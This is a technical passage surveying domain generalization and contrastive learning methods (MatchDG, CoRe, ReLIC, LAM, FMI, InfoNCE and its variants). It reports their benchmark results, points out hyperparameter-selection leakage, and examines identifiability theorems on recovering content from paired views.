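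### Against a well-tuned baseline

Many of these comparisons depend on how well ERM was trained. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test bed, DomainBed, for this reason, and found that carefully tuned ERM rivalled the specialized methods. Mahajan and colleagues also ran MatchDG in DomainBed's set-up for rotated digits, which uses all 70,000 MNIST images at each of six angles and leaves out one angle at a time. They took the ERM results from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The table compares these averages with those from an earlier set-up that has 1,000 images per angle and a different network.

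| Method | 1,000 images per angle | DomainBed set-up |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| Random matches | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| MatchDG | 97.4% | 97.6% |

MatchDG's accuracy was almost the same in both, but ERM's rose four points and passed it. CORAL and MMD, which match the distributions of features, reached 98.1%. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that a larger network in the first phase would have found better matches. That is possible, but with this much data, accuracy had little room to improve.

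Results on PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, changed in a similar way. With an 18-layer network, the first version reported 79.69% for ERM, 82.56% for random matches and 82.03% for MatchDG, so learning the matches did not improve on random matching. In the published version, ERM reached 81.70%, random matches 81.87% and MatchDG 83.21%. ERM improved by 2.01 points between versions, more than MatchDG's final lead of 1.51 points over it. With a 50-layer network, MatchDG reached 86.1%, only 0.4 points above the 85.7% that DomainBed reports for ERM.

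### Choosing settings without the target domain

Every method here has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the number of epochs and the penalty weight λ. If researchers choose the settings that work best in the target domain, they use labelled data that the learner is not supposed to have, and the accuracy they report is too high. For example, if 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80% and the measured values vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 20 will score about 83.7% on average.

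Mahajan and colleagues chose their settings on validation data from the training domains, but for PACS they also reported what happens when the target domain is used:

| Method | 18-layer ResNet, chosen on training domains | 18-layer ResNet, chosen on target | AlexNet, chosen on training domains | AlexNet, chosen on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matches | 81.87% | 82.91% | 69.71% | 71.94% |
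| MatchDG | 83.21% | 84.56% | 69.91% | 72.52% |
| MDGHybrid | 84.35% | 85.53% | 70.46% | 73.31% |

With AlexNet, an older and smaller network, choosing settings on the target domain instead of the training domains raised MatchDG's accuracy by 2.6 points. MatchDG beat ERM by only 1.1 points when settings for both were chosen on the training domains. The way settings are chosen can also change which method ranks higher. RSC, a method that suppresses the features a network relies on most during training, scored 85.15% with the 18-layer network. That is higher than MDGHybrid's score when its settings were chosen on the training domains, but lower than its score when they were chosen on the target. Comparing the two methods therefore requires knowing how RSC's settings were chosen.

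Information can also leak, less obviously, through the choice of penalty weight. In the first version, Mahajan and colleagues chose this weight, λ, for the rotated images with all five training angles available, then used the same value in the tests with two or three angles. The two-angle classifier never trained on images at 15° or 75°, but its λ was chosen in an experiment that included them.

Using only the training domains to choose a model is the honest procedure, but it can select the wrong one. This is clearest with the coloured digits. Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, tested 14 methods on them in DomainBed and chose the settings by holding out each training domain in turn for validation. When the target was the domain with reversed colours, a model that relied on colour did well in both training and validation.

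| Method | Accuracy with reversed colours | Average over the three possible targets |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 37.7% |
| CORAL | 10.0% | 37.8% |
| MMD | 9.9% | 36.6% |
| CausIRL with MMD | 10.1% | 36.8% |
| Feature Matching Intervention | 57.9% | 44.1% |

A classifier that uses colour alone gets 10% accuracy. CausIRL is the closest of these baselines to random matching, since it splits each batch at random into two groups and penalizes the distance between their features. It did no better than ERM.

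Li and Xie's Feature Matching Intervention matches in a different sense and needs only one training domain. It first trains an ordinary classifier, assuming that it will learn the spurious feature. It then draws a subsample in which both true labels are equally common among the images the classifier labels 0 and among those it labels 1. If the classifier used colour, colour no longer predicts the label in the subsample, so a second network trained on the subsample has to rely on other features.

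The method worked when the assumption held but did worse than ERM when it didn't. When the target was the domain in which colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, the training domains disagreed about colour, and the method scored 27.0% against 49.9% for ERM. Li and Xie propose a statistical test to decide whether the first classifier has learned a spurious feature. The test requires labelled images from another domain. In their demonstration, these images come from the domain with reversed colours, which is also the target in the most favourable result.

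On Waterbirds, a second image dataset, Li and Xie chose settings using validation data from the training domains. ERM scored 54.8%, MMD 62.2%, Feature Matching Intervention 64.8% and CausIRL, this time combined with CORAL, 68.6%. MMD and CausIRL, which both penalize feature distances, did help here. However, Li and Xie describe the test set as land birds on water backgrounds. A classifier that called every picture a land bird would score 100% on it, so part of any improvement could come from a general bias toward that answer.

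Li and Xie did not test MatchDG or any other contrastive method, so their results are only indirect evidence about learned matches. They agree with the DomainBed results in that no penalty on feature distances clearly improved on ERM on both image datasets. CORAL beat ERM on both, but only by 0.1 points on the coloured digits and 0.2 on Waterbirds.

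## Other sources of matched pairs

MatchDG infers its pairs from class labels, and many of the pairs are wrong. Researchers can also obtain pairs by photographing an object repeatedly or by altering an image. As with perfect matches, the members of each pair must share their causal features, and every feature that the classifier should ignore must vary within at least some pairs.

### Repeated views of one object

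Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's method, conditional variance regularization (CoRe), uses identifiers such as the name of the person in a photograph. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen group images that share both a label and an identifier, then penalize the variance of the prediction within each group:

average loss + λ · (1/m) Σ_j (1/|S_j|) Σ_{i in S_j} (f(x_i) − μ_j)².

Here S_j is the jth of m groups, f(x_i) is the logit for image i, and μ_j is the average logit in the group. For a pair of images, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between their logits, so CoRe is a form of the matching penalty. For example, if two photographs of one person have logits of 3 and 1, the variance is 1. An image without an identifier forms a group of its own and adds nothing to the sum.

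Grouping examples by label and identifier assumes that the two together fix the causal features, while the style features vary within a group. This is reasonable for two photographs of the same person wearing glasses, but less safe for two X-rays of the same patient with pneumonia, because the disease may have progressed between them.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove two guarantees. The first covers logistic regression when the style features have a linear effect on the image. Images in the same group then differ only along the style directions, so zero within-group variance forces the classifier to ignore those differences. With q style features, q repeated images are enough to cover every direction if their differences are linearly independent. As the sample grows, with λ taken to infinity, the worst-case loss under arbitrarily large style shifts approaches the lowest possible value.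 Under ordinary training, this worst-case loss is infinite, because even a small weight on style makes the loss grow without bound as the shift grows.

The second guarantee covers general losses but only small shifts. Let ξ be the squared size of the largest shift, measured relative to the natural variation of style within a group. To first order, the worst-case loss equals the training loss plus √ξ times the average standard deviation of the loss within groups. This suggests penalizing that standard deviation, with λ = √ξ. To protect against a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, for example, λ should be 0.2. Someone still has to judge how large future shifts will be, and the approximation may fail for large shifts.

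In one experiment, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen classified faces as male or female. Most men in the training data wore glasses and most women didn't, and the test data reversed this. Only 500 of the 16,982 training images counted as grouped observations, yet CoRe reduced the error on the reversed data from 38.5% to 24.1%. However, it raised the error from 2.0% to 5.9% on data where glasses still predicted the label. Grouping images by label alone brought no improvement on the reversed data, so the gain depended on knowing which images showed the same person.

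Another experiment shows that what varies within a group matters. The task was to detect glasses, and the training images with glasses had lower image quality. Reversing this relation raised the error of ordinary training from 2% to 65%. CoRe reduced the error to 28% when it grouped photographs of the same person, and reduced it further when each pair was one photograph at two compression levels, so that only quality differed. Adding these copies to the training data without a penalty made no noticeable difference, because low quality was still associated with glasses.

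### Altered copies of an image

Pairing an image with an altered copy, or augmentation, is easy, but it requires knowing in advance which features are causal. Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020) note in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* that the choice of alterations implicitly defines what counts as style.

A bad choice of pairs can make a representation lose a causal feature. Suppose a learner pairs every digit with a copy rotated by 180°, so that each 6 is paired with what looks like a 9. A representation that is the same for both members of every pair cannot distinguish 6s from 9s. If all ten digits are equally common, the classifier has to guess between 6 and 9 on a fifth of the images, which limits its accuracy to 90%.

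An alteration can also leave a spurious feature unchanged. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, the lungs sat lower in the training images of patients without pneumonia. Flipping an X-ray from left to right doesn't change the lungs' vertical position, so a representation that recorded only that position would have zero penalty on flipped pairs, however many there were.

For MDGHybrid, which adds augmented pairs to MatchDG, Mahajan and colleagues suggest standard alterations such as rotations, horizontal flips and colour changes. With separate weights for the two kinds of pair, the objective in the second phase is

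classification loss + λ₁ · (distance within learned pairs) + λ₂ · (distance within augmented pairs).

The penalty on learned pairs uses data from two real domains, but a pair may match two different objects. The penalty on augmented pairs avoids this problem because each pair contains two versions of the same object. However, those versions differ only in what the augmentation changes, which may not be what differs between hospitals.

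Mitrovic and colleagues use augmentation without class labels. Their method, ReLIC, treats every image as its own class and trains the network to pick out an altered copy of an image from a batch. For image x_i, the probability of choosing image j is proportional to exp(s_ij/τ), where s_ij is the similarity of their altered versions. ReLIC adds a penalty of α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities obtained under different alterations. *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022), which presents a later version, describes the aim as keeping an image's similarities to its positives and negatives stable, and calls this invariant prediction.

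Unlike the contrastive loss, the penalty also depends on how the network divides probability among the incorrect images. Suppose a batch contains three images, the first of which is correct, and the network assigns them probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 under one pair of alterations and 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15 under another. The contrastive loss is the same both times, but the KL divergence is about 0.11 because the alterations changed which of the other two images looked more similar.

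Mitrovic and colleagues justify this training task with the idea of a refinement, a more detailed version of a classification task. Identifying breeds refines the task of separating cats from dogs, and identifying individual images is the finest refinement. They prove that if style changes don't affect how a representation predicts a refinement's labels, they don't affect how it predicts the coarser labels either. The theorem requires invariance to every style change, but augmentations simulate only some of them. Their causal model also assumes that content and style are independent, which is false for the coloured digits.

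ReLIC treats other images of the same class as negatives, so its objective does not encourage mapping a whole class to a single point. This also means that the objective rewards keeping any detail that survives the alterations and helps to identify an image. If the only alterations were rotations, such details would include a digit's colour.

### Pairs that preserve only one class

Some alterations preserve the evidence for one class but not for others. If someone cuts a giraffe out of a photograph and pastes it onto a new background, the giraffe is kept but a zebra behind it may be lost. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) calls the original and altered images a labelled pair. A labelled pair requires less than a perfect match does, since only the causal features for the labelled class have to stay fixed.

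The paper's theory needs only one training domain. If a classifier minimizes the training loss and gives the same prediction for all inputs with the same causal features, it is also optimal in any new domain whose causal features all occurred in training. This result assumes invariance under styles absent from training, whereas the perfect-match theorem tries to derive it from the training pairs. A finite set of pairs can only approximate that condition.

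A learner can compare the members of a pair at several points in the network. Suppose the last hidden layer has four features and the copy of the giraffe photograph replaces grass with trees and removes the zebra:

| Feature | Original | Copy | Weight for giraffe | Weight for zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long neck | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trees | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

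The giraffe logit is 3 in both images, while the zebra logit falls from 3 to 0. The penalties judge this pair very differently:

| What the penalty compares | Value for this pair | What may differ when the penalty is zero |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 11 | Nothing |
| All logits | 9 | Features, if no class score changes |
| All probabilities (KL divergence) | 0.86 | Also the logits, if they all change by the same amount |
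| The logit of the labelled class | 0 | Anything that leaves the giraffe score unchanged |
| Each feature's contribution to that logit | 2 | Features with no weight in the giraffe score |

Matching all features or all logits mainly penalizes the loss of the zebra, although a classifier should respond to that. Matching only the giraffe logit ignores the zebra but misses the reliance on the background, because the changes in grass and trees cancel out. The last penalty, logit attribution matching (LAM), detects this reliance and ignores the stripes. Its formula is

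Σ_u [w_uy f_u(x) − w_uy f_u(x̃)]²,

where x and x̃ are the paired images, f_u is feature u, and w_uy is its weight for the labelled class y. The network can reduce the penalty by making a feature more stable or by giving an unstable feature less weight. Shrinking all the features and enlarging the weights, which defeats a penalty on the features themselves, doesn't help here because the products stay the same.

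Zhang and colleagues classify ReLIC as probability matching, CoRe as logit matching and MatchDG as feature matching. But ReLIC's probabilities are over images rather than classes, and MatchDG's experiments applied the penalty to the class scores.

*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* compares these penalties on five datasets. One of them, iWildCam, contains pictures from wildlife cameras, and its test pictures come from new camera locations. To make pairs, the researchers pasted animals into empty scenes from other locations where the same species sometimes appears. They also made a harder version, iWildCam-N, by adding a small picture of another animal to the background of every image. The iWildCam scores are macro F1, which weights every species equally, and the scores for the other four datasets are accuracy.

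| Training method | Average of five datasets | iWildCam | iWildCam-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with copies added to the data | 78.7 | 36.5 | 28.2 |
| Probability matching (KL) | 80.1 | 40.3 | 26.3 |
| Logit matching | 78.6 | 34.3 | 23.9 |
| Feature matching | 79.0 | 36.0 | 25.3 |
| Matching the labelled class's logit | 80.0 | 38.5 | 28.8 |
| LAM | 81.1 | 41.2 | 29.8 |

ERM without the copies averaged 71.4, so adding the copies to the training data accounts for about three quarters of LAM's improvement. On iWildCam-N, every penalty that covers all classes did worse than no penalty, as one would expect if the copies removed evidence about the second animal. The two penalties in the table that cover only the labelled class did better than no penalty.

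The way the copies are made also affects the results. On ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, the researchers separated objects from their backgrounds in several ways, making copies of about 5% of the training images. LAM scored 88.1% with GrabCut, which traces the object's outline, and 85.9% with rectangular boxes, which include some of the background. With generic alterations such as rotation and colour changes, LAM scored 85.6%, 0.3 points above ERM trained on the same copies. Generic alterations worked much better on microscope images of tumours, where stain colours differ between hospitals. Adding altered copies raised ERM's score from 65.2% to 84.3%, and LAM reached 89.0%.

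### Pairs made by generative models

Image generators can produce changes that are hard to make by cutting and pasting. Zhang and colleagues describe how to turn photographs into other styles with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The procedure adds mild noise to a compressed representation of the photograph, then removes the noise while following a prompt. One prompt specifies a minimalist outline drawing of the named class, without texture.

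The amount of noise affects both whether the copy's style changes and whether its causal features stay the same. Too little noise leaves the copy looking like a photograph, while too much may produce a different dog, making the pair no better than a random match within the class. Human labelers can confirm that the copies still show dogs, but this doesn't establish that each copy shares the original's causal features. The style would also need a separate check, since a copy can keep the right label by barely changing.

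Accuracy in new domains indirectly tests the quality of generated pairs. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* reports 82.8% for ERM, 84.5% with generated copies added to the training data, and 86.0% with LAM. Feature matching on the same pairs scored 81.7%. The copies evidently helped, but forcing all of their features to match reduced accuracy, which suggests that they preserved the class better than they preserved everything else. The test is fair only if the learner gets no generated copies in the style of the test domain. Even then, the copies carry information from the generator's training images that the other methods lack.

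Another way to make matched pairs is to train a network to translate images from one domain to another. Zhang et al. credit Robey et al. and Wang et al. with doing this. Translation may change the object when objects are correlated with domains. If most sevens in the second domain have a bar, a network that learns to produce typical images of that domain may add a bar to a plain seven. On rotated digits, one could detect such a change by comparing the generated image with its true counterpart, but most datasets have no true counterparts.

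### Balancing a feature that the network has learned

Feature Matching Intervention (FMI) needs no pairs and only one training domain, because it balances the data on a feature that a first classifier has learned. Li and Xie borrow this idea from studies of treatment effects, which match treated and untreated people on other characteristics.

Suppose there are 2,000 digits, half in each of two colours, and colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. A first classifier that relies on colour assigns label 1 to 1,000 images, of which 900 have label 1 and 100 have label 0. FMI keeps all 100 images with label 0 and a random 100 of the 900 with label 1, then balances the images classified as 0 in the same way. In the remaining 400 images, colour does not predict the label, but shape still agrees with it 75% of the time, so a second classifier trained on these images can learn shape. In practice,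 Li and Xie train both classifiers together and balance each batch during training.

The premise here is that the first classifier has learned the spurious feature and only that feature. Li and Xie also assume that

- the label depends on which side of a hyperplane the causal features fall, with a fixed probability q < ½ of being flipped,
- the hidden features determine the input, and the input determines them,
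- domains differ through interventions on the hidden features, and
- the range of each hidden feature is the same in every domain and surrounds zero.

Under these assumptions, their theorem states that FMI minimizes the worst-case error over all such domains.

The assumptions are hard to satisfy together. If the label noise is independent of all the hidden features, the best training classifier is the causal one. A spurious classifier can match its accuracy only by making the same predictions on the training data. Balancing the labels within each group of examples that share a prediction then also removes the information in the causal feature, so the second classifier has nothing to learn. The coloured digits raise a different problem because their label affects the spurious feature. The proof starts from the claim that the best classifier in every domain has error q, which is 25% for these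 digits, but colour alone gives an error of only 10% or 20% in the usual training domains.

FMI can still work when the first classifier relies on a spurious feature that is easy to learn but sometimes wrong. Li and Xie tested it on synthetic data modelled on cows and camels, in which the background signal is 100 times as large as the animal signal. Test error averaged 41% for ERM and 45% for IRM, while FMI's rounded to 0%. On the coloured digits, FMI did well when the test reversed the colours but scored only 27.0% when colour agreed with the label in 90% of test images.

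FMI's low accuracy in the second case is more likely to come from balancing the wrong feature than from a shortage of examples. Li and Xie suggest that balancing discarded too many examples and that longer training would help, but a shortage would tend to push accuracy towards 50%, not far below it. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training domain and 10% in the other, or 45% overall if the domains were equally large. Colour was therefore a weak predictor overall, and the first classifier probably relied on shape. Balancing on shape would leave colour as the only useful feature, with a slight tendency to disagree with the label. A second classifier that learned this reversed rule would be right 55% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test.

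## What contrastive learning provably recovers from paired views

The matching penalty makes the representations of paired inputs similar, but it doesn't make a network keep everything the inputs share. Identifiability theory is about when a learner can recover all of it. In this theory, *content* means the hidden variables that stay fixed within a pair, and *style* means those that vary. With perfectly matched digits, content includes the shape of the strokes and style includes the camera angle.

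### Recovering a block of variables

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) formally defines block-identifiability, which requires Φ to keep all of the content and nothing else. This means there must be an invertible function r such that Φ(x) = r(c) for every input x with content c.

Suppose the content consists of slant and stroke width, and the task is to tell slanted digits from upright ones:

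| Representation | Block-identifies the content | Separates slant from width | Allows perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (slant, width) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (slant + width, slant − width) | Yes | No | Yes |
| slant | No, width is missing | No | Yes |
| (slant, width, camera angle) | No, it includes style | Yes | Yes |

Training accuracy cannot distinguish these representations. The third would fail on a new task that requires stroke width. The fourth is risky in a new domain because the classifier may have learned to use the angle. Mixing slant and width does not harm a flexible classifier, which can recover either from their sum and difference.

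### The theorem and its premises

In the model of von Kügelgen and colleagues, a function f turns content and style into an input, x = f(c, s). The second view is x̃ = f(c, s̃), where a random subset of the style variables has changed. Content may cause style but not the reverse, because changing the style would then change the content too. Unlike the theory behind ReLIC, this theorem doesn't assume that content and style are independent, so it allows a digit's shape to influence its colour.

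The learner chooses Φ to minimize

E‖Φ(x) − Φ(x̃)‖² − H(Φ(x)).

The first term measures how far apart the two views are. H is the differential entropy, which measures how widely the outputs spread. Φ has n_c outputs between 0 and 1, where n_c is the number of content variables. The theorem states that, with unlimited data, every smooth Φ that minimizes this objective block-identifies the content, under these premises:

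- The function f is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- The hidden variables are continuous and have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere.
- Both views in a pair have exactly the same content.
- Each style variable has a positive probability of changing, and the changes cover every small variation around its current value.
- The learner knows n_c.

The entropy term prevents collapse. If a single output is uniform on an interval of width w, its entropy is ln w, which is 0 for the full interval (w = 1) and −4.6 for a hundredth of it, and falls without limit as the output approaches a constant. Mapping each class to one point also gives an entropy of minus infinity, so the objective rules out class collapse, which the MatchDG loss permits.

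The proof has three steps.

1. The distance between views cannot be negative, and the entropy of outputs between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0, so the objective is never below 0. One function that reaches 0 converts the content to percentiles. A digit whose slant is at the 70th percentile gets 0.7 as its first output. If its width is at the 20th percentile among digits with that slant, it gets 0.2 as its second. These outputs are uniform and equal in both views. Every other minimizer must therefore also have uniform outputs that are equal in both views.
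2. Suppose a minimizer depends on the camera angle somewhere. Because it is smooth, it must then rise or fall steadily over some small range of angles. Pairs with two different angles in that range occur with positive probability, and their outputs differ, which contradicts the first step.
3. Φ(x) is therefore a function of the content alone. If that function gave two contents the same output, it would have to turn back on itself somewhere. Outputs would pile up at the turning point, so they could not be uniform. The function is therefore invertible.

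The last step needs a density that is positive everywhere, which is slightly stronger than the stated premise. Suppose one content variable has density 1.5c² between −1 and 1, which is zero only at c = 0. Then |c|³ is uniform between 0 and 1 but not invertible, because c and −c give the same output. (The theorem excludes an output of exactly 0, which occurs here at c = 0, but functions that fold in the middle of the range avoid this problem.) The weaker claim that Φ is invertible in a small region around almost every content value still holds. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, claim only this local form of recovery in their theorem.

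The second step is more careful than the corresponding step in Theorem 1 of Mahajan and colleagues, because it derives a contradiction from small changes that occur in the data. But neither step covers styles that never occur in training.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove two versions without the entropy term. One fits a full generative model to the pairs, and the other uses an invertible encoder and aligns only its first n_c outputs. An invertible encoder cannot collapse because it keeps all the information in the input, but invertibility makes it hard to use on large images.

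### How recovery fails without each premise

In the two-dimensional example from earlier sections, the learner observes x1 = x_c + α and x2 = α. If x2 is missing, x1 alone does not determine the content x_c. If the offset α also varies continuously within pairs, x1 changes while x_c stays the same, and the only smooth functions of x1 that take the same value on both views of every pair are constants.

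A gap in the density can let the representation encode style. Suppose cameras photograph digits at angles of 0° to 10° or 80° to 90°, and both views in a pair always come from the same range. Let u be a single content variable, uniform between 0 and 1. A representation could output u/2 for the low angles and (1 + u)/2 for the high ones. Its outputs are uniform and equal within every pair, so it minimizes the objective, but it also encodes which range the angle came from. Pairs with one view from each range would rule it out, which is a reason to match inputs from different domains.

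If stroke width changes within pairs, it is no longer content, and a representation that encodes it will differ between the two views. An encoder with just enough outputs for the remaining content will drop stroke width, even if the label depends on it.

The opposite error occurs when a style variable never changes, like the ink colour in the earlier example, because it then meets the theorem's definition of content. The same problem can arise when style variables change only together. If an alteration moves a digit and its background by the same distance, their relative position stays the same, and a representation can encode it without penalty. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that common image alterations violate the premise in this way. They recommend altering both views rather than comparing the original with one altered copy. If each alteration independently changes a variable with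 probability 0.75, the variable differs between two altered views with probability 0.94.

Choosing the wrong n_c also changes what the encoder recovers. With one output for two content variables, Φ can keep slant and drop width, or keep some mixture of the two. With three outputs, a function of the two content variables alone would fill only a surface inside the cube, and its output would have an entropy of minus infinity. The encoder therefore has to add style to spread its outputs. In simulations, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that encoders with too few outputs recovered a partial mixture of content, while those with too many included some style.

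### From entropy to negative pairs

Entropy is hard to compute for a neural network's outputs, so practitioners use a contrastive loss instead. The standard one is InfoNCE. For a batch of K pairs, its value for input i, less the constant log K, is

−sim(Φ(x_i), Φ(x̃_i))/τ + log[ (1/K) Σ_j exp(sim(Φ(x_i), Φ(x̃_j))/τ) ].

If the similarity is minus the squared distance, the first term is the alignment term. The second term is large when many other outputs lie near Φ(x_i). Its average over the data roughly estimates minus the entropy of the outputs, using more points as K grows. Unlike MatchDG, InfoNCE treats other members of the same class as negatives, so it pushes them apart.

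Von Kügelgen and colleagues take this link as a theoretical justification for InfoNCE, but Cai and colleagues claim formal guarantees only for the alignment-and-entropy objective. They note that the large-batch limit of the loss need not have the same minimizers as that objective.

When the temperature τ is too high, the InfoNCE loss can be lower for an encoder that loses information. Suppose the encoder has one output between 0 and 1, all pairs match exactly and the number of negatives is unlimited. At τ = 1, the loss is −0.15 if the outputs are uniform but −0.38 if half the inputs map to 0 and half to 1, even though two points cannot encode a continuous variable. At τ = 0.01 the order reverses, with a loss of −1.80 for the uniform outputs and −0.69 for the two points. An encoder with unbounded outputs can get the same effect as lowering τ by scaling its outputs up.

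### Tests on simulated data

Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated five content and five style variables, mixed them with an invertible three-layer network, and trained an encoder with InfoNCE. They then used a flexible regression to predict the true variables from the representation and scored the predictions by R², the share of variance explained.

Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, extended the theorem to pairs from different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a microphone. Each sensor has its own mixing function, its own encoder and some hidden variables that affect it alone, such as background noise. The objective subtracts the average entropy of the two encoders' outputs. Under otherwise similar premises, each encoder recovers the shared content up to an invertible function. Daunhawer and colleagues repeated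 the simulation for this case:

| Probability that each style variable changes | Dependence among the hidden variables | Content / style, same mixing (von Kügelgen and colleagues) | Content / style, different mixing (Daunhawer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | None | 1.00 / 0.07 | 0.99 / 0.00 |
| 0.75 | None | 1.00 / 0.06 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| 0.75 | Within content and within style | 0.98 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 0.56 |
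| 0.75 | As above, and content causes style | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.95 / 0.89 |

The scores for sensor-specific variables were 0.00 throughout. Content scores were close to 1 in every setting, so the representations kept nearly all of the content. It is harder to tell whether they kept only content.

In the last row, style is partly predictable from content, so even a perfect representation would have a high style score. A better test would compare the learned representation's style score with the score obtained from the true content variables.

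That explanation doesn't work for the third row, where content does not influence style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that three outputs were almost enough to predict five correlated content variables, and they concluded that the encoder used the remaining outputs for style. At a minimum of the theorem's objective, all five outputs would encode content, however strong the correlations. So either training had not reached a minimum, or InfoNCE has a different minimum from the theorem's objective.

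### Tests on images and captions

For a harder test, von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-rendered scenes that each show one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, under a coloured spotlight. Ten continuous variables describe the positions, rotation and colours in each scene. The researchers made pairs either by changing these hidden variables and rendering the scene again, or by altering the finished image. The encoder had eight outputs. The table gives classification accuracy for the object and R² for the other variables.

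| What differs between the views | Object class | Object position | Spotlight position | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden colours | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Colours of the finished image | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Hidden positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Small crops of the finished image | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and image colours | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

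The object class is the same in both views in every row, so it should always count as content. When the views were made by changing the hidden variables, the encoder preserved the class perfectly. With crops alone, it learned the background colour and identified the object no better than chance. Distorting the colours as well removed this shortcut, and accuracy rose to 100%.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues offer several explanations. Distorting an image's colours creates combinations that the renderer never produces, and the encoder may encode whatever stays fixed in them instead of the class. Image alterations also tend to change several hidden variables at once. Finally, the theorem assumes continuous variables, but the class is discrete.

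With crops and colour distortion combined, the spotlight's position could still be predicted from the representation with an R² of 0.93, although the paper describes the class as the only content left. The position was sampled independently of the class, so the encoder must have kept information about it in addition to the class. An encoder can therefore support high classification accuracy while keeping a lot of style.

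Daunhawer and colleagues extended these scenes with captions. The captions always matched the images in the object's shape and position, but only roughly in its colour, because the colour names came from one of three randomly chosen palettes. The encoders captured shape and position well once they had three or four outputs. With more outputs they also encoded colour, partly because position influenced it. They mostly discarded variables that affected only the image, such as the object's rotation.

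Phrasing was an exception. It affected only the caption and its five variants were equally irrelevant, yet a classifier could identify the variant from the text representation with 48% to 80% accuracy. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete. If they are right, the theorem may also fail for class labels, which are discrete too.

### Several views that each show only part of the object

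Different pairs of views can also share different hidden variables. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, give the example of a patient who has several medical tests. An X-ray may show a broken bone, an MRI scan may show damage to nearby tissue, and a blood sample may show an infection. Each view depends on some of the hidden variables, and the content of a group of views is the set of variables that every view in the group depends on.

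Their running example has six hidden variables and four views:

| View | Hidden variables it depends on |
|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| x₂ | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| x₃ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| x₄ | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Yao and colleagues prove that minimizing the distances between the encodings of all the views, while keeping the entropy of each encoder's outputs high, block-identifies the variables that all the views share. Adding a view can shrink this block but never enlarge it. For example, views x₁ and x₂ share variables 1, 2, 3 and 5, but all four views share only 1 and 2. Similarly, if one hospital's scanner misses a causal feature, the content shared by all hospitals excludes that feature, however clearly the other scanners show it.

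Aligning smaller groups of views recovers the rest of the shared information, but training separate encoders for every group takes a lot of computation. Four views form 11 groups of two or more, which would require 28 encoders. Yao and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem that needs only one encoder per view. For each group, a list of zeros and ones selects the outputs to align. For x₁ and x₂, the selection for the first encoder could be [1, 1, 1, 0, 1], which leaves out its estimate of variable 4.

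The second theorem also applies when the number of variables each group shares is unknown. Among the solutions that minimize the alignment-and-entropy loss, the method chooses the one that selects the most outputs. It still requires the number of hidden variables that each view depends on. Yao and colleagues apply the entropy term to a transformed copy of the representation, because maximizing entropy pushes outputs to be uniform and therefore independent, and the true variables may be dependent.

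### When every variable changes by a different amount

Few real pairs share anything exactly. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, argue that image alterations change every hidden variable to some extent, some far more than others. They model the second view by

p(z⁺ | z) ∝ exp(−Σ_i Λ_i (z⁺_i − z_i)²),

where z contains the hidden variables and a larger Λ_i keeps variable i closer to its original value. Zimmermann and co-authors (2021) had shown that InfoNCE recovers all the variables if they vary equally. In simulations where five variables varied more than the other five, Rusak and colleagues found that InfoNCE lost the more variable ones, with an R² near 0.

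Their loss, AnInfoNCE, replaces InfoNCE's single temperature with a learned weight for each output. They prove that minimizing it recovers every hidden variable, up to rotations and reflections among variables with equal Λ_i. The proof assumes that the hidden variables are uniform on a sphere and vary according to the formula above. On digits produced by a generative model, with values of Λ_i from 5 to 50, AnInfoNCE's recovery score was 99.7%, compared with 77.4% for InfoNCE.

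On photographs, the true hidden variables are unknown. Rusak and colleagues instead measured how well a linear classifier could detect alterations such as greyscale or changed contrast from the representation, where guessing gives 50%:

| Dataset | Loss | Accuracy on classes | Average accuracy on alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR10 | AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
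| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

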